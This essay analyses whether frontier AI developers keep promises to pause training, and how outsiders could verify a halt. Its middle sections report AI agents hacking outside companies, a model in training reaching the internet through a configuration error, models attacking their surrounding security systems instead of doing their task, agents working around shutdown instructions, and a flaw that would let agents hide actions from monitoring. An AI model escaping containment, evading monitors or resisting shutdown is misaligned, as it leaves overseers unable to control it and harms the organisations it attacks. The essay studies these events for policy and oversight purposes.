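| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired the external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting the internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance with the accord | "Will aim to" |

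Because the accord sets dates, it is much easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. By mid-January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. The accord's softest wording covers the meeting where directors would find out whether their company had complied.

The first deadline should be easy for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have been admitting embedded evaluators since the autumn, but it may require more from the others. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks they assessed a zero for internal audit. They gave xAI 5 percent for the measures it would take to reduce risk, the lowest score in that category.

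### Which promises did companies keep?

Companies did best on promises they could fulfil with a single public act. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments joined a forum for sharing safety practices, and the leading American developers all published a safety framework, as promised at Seoul. But companies also failed to keep some promises that were precise, cheap and visible. For example, half the signatories scored zero on bug bounties. Only five companies had published safety evaluations, although a safety report costs little compared with training a model.

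Commercial interest explains the results better than cost does. Describing a model's abilities attracts customers. Six of the eight companies that make audio or image models sat on the steering committee of the industry's labelling standard, so they had already invested in labelling. A safety report does little for sales and can delay a launch. A precise threshold is even less attractive to a company because it only restricts what the company can do later. On this account, companies published frameworks to look responsible and kept them vague to preserve their freedom.

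The evidence is biased towards visible promises, because researchers can score only what they can see. A company may protect its model weights very well and say nothing about it. The leading developers also have the largest policy teams and publish the most, which raises their scores whether or not they are the most careful. The record therefore supports the conclusion that companies often fail to carry out the inconvenient parts of voluntary commitments when nobody is checking, but not that they would break a specific promise that a government was watching closely.

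The promises Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June 2026, under threat of new export controls, are closer to that case. By early December, Lutnick had not publicly accused the company of breaking them. This is only one company over five months, but a threat that specific might work where the White House commitments and the Seoul pledge did not.

A promise to halt training has most of the features associated with poor compliance. Keeping it would cost a company more than keeping any promise in the three documents, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the company had kept it. A promise to withdraw a product is easier to check, because customers notice within minutes when a model disappears.

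The accord will soon provide more evidence. If companies behave as they did after Seoul, all six will probably have hired or at least announced an auditor by the new year, and the disagreements will be about how much the auditor may examine. An auditor with access to training records, rather than only policy documents, could confirm whether a company had stopped a training run.

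## Have AI companies kept their own promises to stop?

Frontier developers have also written stopping rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such frameworks share a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. For two years that commitment constrained the companies very little, because their models rarely came near the strictest thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment. That summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work, mostly without a written rule requiring it.

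### Anthropic's original rule

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to adopt stricter protections against misuse and theft if a model crossed a set capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called these packages of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its ability to comply.

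Suppose a model crossed the biology threshold in June and the protections against theft would not be ready until September. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to wait until September to train a stronger model, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's policy was vaguest about the most dangerous models. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, as the company acknowledged when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Because the policy had not yet described the safeguards for those higher levels, nobody could have shown that the company had failed to provide them.

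Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its relevant models in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost, but it also made the standard easier to meet that month. According to its online revision log (Anthropic 2026), version 2.2 took effect on 14 May and removed the need to guard against sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a foreign state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, and few companies could stop such an insider, but the change relaxed the rule just as it was about to apply.

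The log also records some small breaches, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2024. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It then extended the deadline to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed work.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the requirement to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed to Business Insider that it was dropping its promise to stop training or delay releases when a model's capabilities outpaced the company's safety measures. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which suggests that it might still pause if it had one.

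The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest measures are now in the second group. Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments", and it grades its own progress on them.

In return, outsiders get more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' dangers, its safeguards and any gap between those safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with few or no redactions. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. A government could learn from a Risk Report that Anthropic's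 safeguards were inadequate, but the finding would not oblige the company to stop.

In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do without a written policy.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic's first reason for the rewrite was that its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

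Anthropic also said that government action had been slow and that it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

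These are good reasons to stop promising the safeguards, but they don't justify dropping the pause. The pause was meant for cases where Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time. If nobody could build them, the old rule required Anthropic to stop until somebody could. Anthropic was no longer willing to do that while others carried on. Its statement to Business Insider, which cited "heightened competition", was closer to the real reason than the talk of ambiguous tests. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if a careful company paused and less careful ones did not. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the promise.

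An Anthropic employee defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

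A commenter on the same LessWrong post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some had contrasted it with vaguer assurances and told him to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

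The employee is right about the text, and the commenter has a fair complaint about what staff told him. There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained a model while its own rule required a pause. It removed the rule openly, with reasons, before reaching the levels where the rule would have been hardest to keep. Still, anyone who had relied on Anthropic to stop at those levels lost that assurance and had no way to object.

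### OpenAI's rule and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

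The 2025 version added a clause on competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would first have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
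- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

The clause drew immediate criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. It lets OpenAI loosen its rules under competitive pressure, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions for doing so. But OpenAI must at least announce any loosening. It does not appear to have used the clause so far, and its announcements in 2026 mostly added requirements.

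A more damaging criticism was that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. The 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this and argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". When a model approached that level in August 2026, the company still had to design much of its response.

OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since then. Most of it dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". By 18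 November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group "may" review those decisions.

### Google and Meta

Google's 2025 framework made its safeguards depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones, which resembles OpenAI's clause on rivals. Meta's exemption for dangers that a competitor's model already poses is similar.

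In August 2026 Meta reported that its Muse model had hacked another company because of a misconfigured test. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Public pressure can't make a company stop after an incident it hasn't disclosed.

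### The summer pauses

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and four other services. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then checked its other research work case by case.

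OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

Pausing reinforcement learning made sense because a model rewarded for passing a test can learn to cheat. Anthropic and OpenAI both identified their training environments as part of the problem (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause gave OpenAI time to isolate its environments better and extend its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

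On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It slowed Astra's release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the clearest case of a company following its own written rule even though this delayed its work. OpenAI applied the Critical safeguards before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, and kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

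On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. Four days earlier, on 28 August, it had restarted the large training run for a future version of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself.

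Anthropic was slower to say what it had stopped. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some work after its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, and after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards in both cases.

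Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own in-house tests. It also shut down its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most training in these environments had resumed by the end of August, but some stayed off until staff could review them or install better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Teams reassigned from product work to security had to meet set criteria before returning.

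The two statements don't strictly contradict, because Anthropic had paused parts of its training rather than a whole model. But the shutdown had probably begun by 14 August, so someone who read only that statement would have thought Anthropic was carrying on as normal.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down", a view that the events of September supported.

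### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training used a configuration error to get onto the internet and reach an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI had cut back the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication.

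OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It restarted both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public did not learn of the restart until OpenAI announced it three weeks later, on 23 October. Training now runs without internet access.

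During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the training environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection. The summer pauses had therefore ended before the environments were secure, and OpenAI had judged them ready without searching them thoroughly enough.

Outside evaluators could not confirm that the problem was solved in October either. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

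On 28 September, OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. On 18 November, it was still citing the model as one it had held back. This stop put sales at risk more directly than a training pause, though OpenAI could keep selling the original Astra.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Unlike the earlier stops, this delay was not prompted by an incident, according to the company. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with the company's safety progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic moved more staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

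Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models and put off full internal use of one of them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays". He announced them 11 days after Anthropic raised $81 billion from new shareholders and the week after its share price fell below the offer price. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have chosen another time.

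The delay is the best evidence that a frontier developer will give up something valuable before it is forced to. But Anthropic alone decides how long the delay lasts. The table lists the main stops of 2026.

| Company | What stopped | Trigger | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed first, under stricter controls |
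| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | The breach and Astra's possible Critical rating | Until 28 August | Restarted under new security rules |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A model reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among its researchers | At least 51 days | Still held back on 18 November |
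| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and some cyber tests | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks for the environments | Most training resumed, some environments stayed off |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Safety work keeping pace with development | No end date announced | Suspended as of 30 November |

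### Why some promises held

A public incident made the biggest difference to whether companies paused. In February, before any of the year's breaches had become known, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Six months later it was pausing work even though its new policy did not require it. An incident gives executives a specific fault to fix and an explanation for investors, and it alarms staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

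The burden of stopping also mattered, and it depended mainly on how long the stop would last. OpenAI's Critical rule held for 25 days, until the company decided its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic's old rule might have stopped the company for years, because it did not know how to build the safeguards required at higher levels. Companies have kept to a stop when they could see how it would end, but none has yet had to keep to one without a foreseeable end.

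Competition limited the length of the stops. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down over the summer, without any announced agreement, so neither gave the other a clear advantage. Competition may also explain why Anthropic waits only 14 days before letting a new model help build the next one, while Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the gap to investors who want new models quickly.

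A company's freedom to rewrite its own rules matters most when a rule is about to become expensive to follow. Anthropic used that freedom to remove a duty, and OpenAI is using it to add duties. Neither needed anyone's permission, and OpenAI could remove its new requirements just as easily next year, as long as it published the change.

A government might demand a halt without a public incident. In 2026 the companies chose what to stop and, except for the June export order, when to restart. They would have neither choice if officials set the date for a 90-day halt to large training runs.

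## Could a company carry out a halt, and could outsiders check?

Suppose a developer accepts the Commerce Secretary's letter and agrees to suspend its large training runs for 90 days. Its engineers could probably end the runs the same day. Convincing the government of this would be much harder, because a data centre that has stopped training can stay just as busy with other work.

How fast a company can stop, and what is left afterwards, depends on the activity. The times in the table are estimates. Only the figure for hosted models is supported by an actual case, Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in under five hours. No developer appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill.

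| What stops | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A large pretraining run | Minutes to hours | A saved copy of the unfinished model |
| Further training | Hours for big runs, days or weeks to find every small one | Every version saved so far |
| Internal use | Hours to block access, longer to replace the model in the company's own systems | The weights, and the code and data the model has produced |
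| A hosted model | Hours | The weights, and any copies on customers' own systems |
| Openly published weights | Impossible | Every copy that anyone has downloaded |

### Ending a training run

Engineers can halt a training run by saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights and the other data needed to continue, and then stopping the job. Developers already save checkpoints regularly because a frontier run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, and some of them fail along the way. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips.

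A company that saves a checkpoint before a 90-day halt can resume training on day 91 from where it left off. A checkpoint is also a working model, though usually a weaker one than the finished version, so staff can use it and thieves can steal it. A government that feared the model itself might want the company to delete its checkpoints or lock them away. Deletion could destroy months of work, so a company would resist it far more than a pause.

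Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers should avoid promising release dates and plan other projects for the chips a halt would leave idle. These steps make a halt cheaper but harder to see from outside.

### Further training and internal use

Stopping all training takes longer because many teams run small jobs of their own. It can also prevent the repair that would end the halt. Alaga and Schuett want a developer to pause fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts a finished model), but they also suggest using it to make a dangerous model safer during the pause. Fable returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. A strict ban on training would have ruled that out, so a halt of any length needs an exception for safety work. Companies could stretch this exception, since training that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

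A company could end internal use mostly by withdrawing permissions, but this could disrupt it more than any other step. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week investigation by METR. Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be far too high. Even so, a company that lost such a model overnight would do much less research, including safety research.

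Companies also use AI models to monitor other models, and a ban on all internal use could remove that safeguard. A better demand would name the models that must stop and let the company keep using older ones for monitoring. Because some AI agents have worked around shutdown instructions in tests, engineers should cut off the computers the agents run on rather than rely on telling them to stop.

### Withdrawing a product

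Much of the disruption from withdrawing a hosted model falls on customers who have built software on it, because their requests to the model start to fail. Most could switch to an older model or a competitor's, but the replacement may respond differently to the same instructions. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes would have to test the new one before trusting it. In 2025 Anthropic's published practice was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a model, but in June 2026 customers got only a few hours.

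A company can reduce this harm by keeping the previous model ready and moving customers to it automatically, one of the gentler tools the Kill Switch bill mentions. Customers can also test a second supplier in advance. Neither measure helps with copies outside the company's control, such as those on the Pentagon's own systems.

### Open weights

No one can halt the use or development of a model whose weights are already public. The developer can take down the download page and stop releasing new versions, but existing copies keep working and their owners can train them further. Alaga and Schuett therefore argue that developers should not publish the weights of frontier models. They add that publishing weaker models is often valuable, and that most models are not at the frontier.

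OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025. The model runs on a single high-end chip, so even strict limits on large data centres would not stop people from using it. If a company publishes its models' weights, its promise to halt can cover only models it has not yet released, so an official worried about a model would have to act before its release.

### Why a narrow demand can stop everything

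The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access to Fable because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

A company can sort its users only by what it knows about them. It usually has an email address, a payment method and a rough location, none of which reveals citizenship. But it can easily check whether an organisation is on an approved list, and the government used such a list to bring Mythos 5 back two weeks later. Officials who want a narrow halt should therefore define its target using records the company already keeps. Otherwise the company must choose between stopping everyone and risking a violation.

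A halt to training can spread in the same way. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers pause any model similar to a dangerous one in design, size, training data or computing power, but they do not say how to measure similarity. A company that faced heavy fines for misjudging similarity would stop more than officials intended. If it faced no penalty, it would probably decide that very few of its models were similar.

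### What a government could see

An official can check whether a company has withdrawn a hosted model by trying to use it through an ordinary customer account. This test would miss a company that kept serving a few chosen customers or offered the same model under a new name, but either would be hard to hide for long from competitors and former customers.

A training run has no customers who would notice it stopping, and the data centre would look the same from outside on the first day of a halt. Checking a halt to training takes evidence from computing records, electricity use, chips or people.

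**Computing records** are the most direct evidence of a halt. Large clusters use software that assigns jobs to chips and logs how long each job runs, so an inspector with access could see a training run end. But the company keeps the logs and could label a training job as something else, so an inspector would want to check them against records the company does not control.

Electricity use is one source of independent evidence, because the utility has its own meter. A sharp drop would support the company's claim that its chips were idle. If the company had moved the chips to other work, there would be no drop, and the meter alone could not show whether training had stopped. Training can leave a pattern in the power draw, which rises and falls as thousands of chips work in step. But operators have reason to smooth out these swings to protect the grid, and that also hides the pattern.

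Chips are easier to count than calculations, since only a few companies make the best ones. Officials could use a register of chips to see where a large training run could take place, but not what the chips were doing. The register would omit smuggled chips, and an American one might omit chips that the company rented abroad.

Occasional inspections would not be enough to verify a halt. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in practice. At that rate, 100,000 of them would take about 28 hours to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in Anthropic's legislative proposal. Coordination between chips slows real runs somewhat, but a company could still finish one between two monthly inspections.

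### Research on verifying a pause

The most detailed recent design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone and wants governments to prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented at a 2026 conference, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would sort training runs by size:

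- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train freely.

To enforce this, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and move any large group of chips into monitored facilities. A group kept outside those facilities could be no larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips using supply records, power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing.

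The limit of 16 chips looks sensible for large runs. At 10^15 operations a second each, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the level at which training is forbidden. But they would pass 10^22 operations in about a week, so a small group with no inspector nearby could do training that required approval.

A harder problem is telling training from inference, which means running a model to produce outputs. Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running, so their inspectors must be able to tell the difference. But a model also runs inference during reinforcement learning, when it generates attempts at tasks, so much of this training could look to a monitor like serving customers.

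Scher and colleagues think their scheme, which nobody has tried, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They also accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the political will does not exist.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They identify six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They think governments could eventually use these methods to verify compliance, but that engineers have yet to build or test much of the technology. The Fudan analysts were therefore broadly right that the means of verifying a worldwide pause did not exist.

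Washington could more easily check a halt by a single American company that had agreed to stop, because it would not need to search foreign territory for secret data centres and the company could let inspectors in. Much of the remaining difficulty would be in arranging access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have been negotiating with outside evaluators since September.

### Evaluators inside the companies

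Embedded evaluators can see things that no meter records, such as plans for the next run and disagreements among staff. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such evaluators are essential. Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. According to Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development.

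Anthropic was the first to act on its September pledge. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun receiving employee-level access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

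Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, evaluates models through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays it directly for that work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines. The objection is strong because a consulting firm that reported a broken halt promise would risk a commercial partnership.

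OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November, just over two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
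| Apollo Research | Selected models and training data, with six people on site for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
| Transluce | A handful of models and some internal safety tests, for six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

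Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. This is better evidence than critics' complaints, because Transluce had just signed the agreement and had little reason to make its terms sound worse than they were. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI keeps the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism.

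OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four groups are good choices and is glad the work is happening, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems right so far. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a good test of whether OpenAI is moving towards the pledge or away from it.

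### What evaluators may publish

Redactions can make an outside assessment hard to check even when the assessor has good access. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also said the study was separate from the September pledge, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

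His reason is fair for research methods but hardly applies to a halt, because the fact that a training run has stopped reveals very little about how to build a model. A company that wanted outsiders to believe its promise could agree in advance never to redact that fact.

METR's access let it question Anthropic's own judgement. It read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who saw only the public version would have struggled to make that argument.

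### Auditors and staff

The external auditors that the White House accord requires by the end of December could also confirm a halt, if companies let them see computing records as well as policies. Auditors normally examine a sample of records afterwards, so they could miss a short training run or a data centre the company did not list. An evaluator embedded in the company is more likely to hear about either.

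Employees are the source of information that a company can control least. A frontier training run needs engineers, electricity and a lot of money, so dozens of people would probably know if the company had secretly restarted one. California's SB 53 protects some staff who report such things. But employees may stay quiet out of loyalty or because they own shares, and they would know less about a run if AI agents did more of the work.

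Staff may also be afraid to speak. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, apparently a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the firings could discourage staff from contacting an evaluator.

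OpenAI's agreement with Apollo adds another obstacle. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report a secret training run would therefore be identified to OpenAI before giving the evaluators any details.

### Checking a 90-day halt

Confirming a halt should be easier than judging whether a model is safe. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and received so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. An evaluator who only needed to confirm that a training run had stopped could compare job logs with electricity meter readings, check the dates on saved checkpoints and interview a few engineers privately.

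The evaluator would need a list of every data centre the company owns or rents, and would have to stay for the whole 90 days. The right to publish quickly would matter as much. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers. But if the evaluator found a secret training run on day 80, a two-week delay would keep the breach from the public until the halt was over.

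## What would give a company reason to comply?

An evaluator who finds a secret training run can expose a broken promise, but whether a company would start such a run depends on what it stands to gain and lose when the government demands a halt. Executives may judge that very differently than they did when they made the promise, because promising costs almost nothing and halting may cost billions. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A company may sincerely choose the best plan today and find that it is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

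A company's promise to halt is credible if the company will be better off keeping it than breaking it when the government demands a halt. Honest executives have an extra reason to keep their word, but outsiders cannot measure honesty, and executives leave. The company's other incentives are easier to estimate.

### Two companies and a halt

Suppose companies A and B are tied for the lead, and each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to halt training. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

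| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B halts, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by halting. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise does not change the payoffs if breaking it has no consequences.

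Suppose a government imposes a penalty on any company that continues. If B halts, A gets 3 by halting and 4 minus the penalty by continuing, so halting is better for A if the penalty is above 1. If B continues, A gets 0 by halting and 2 minus the penalty by continuing, so A halts only if the penalty is above 2.

A penalty above 2 therefore makes each company halt whatever the other does. With a penalty between 1 and 2, both halting is stable because neither company gains by restarting alone, but both continuing is also stable because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

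In that middle range, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to halt. With a penalty of 1.2, A should halt only if it thinks the chance is above 80 percent, while with a penalty of 1.9, a 10 percent chance is enough. Inspection reduces the penalty needed, because a company that can see its rival's training run has ended has less reason to resume its own. Inspection also makes violations more likely to be caught, which raises the expected penalty. A company that expects to be caught half the time will treat a penalty of 3 as 1.5.

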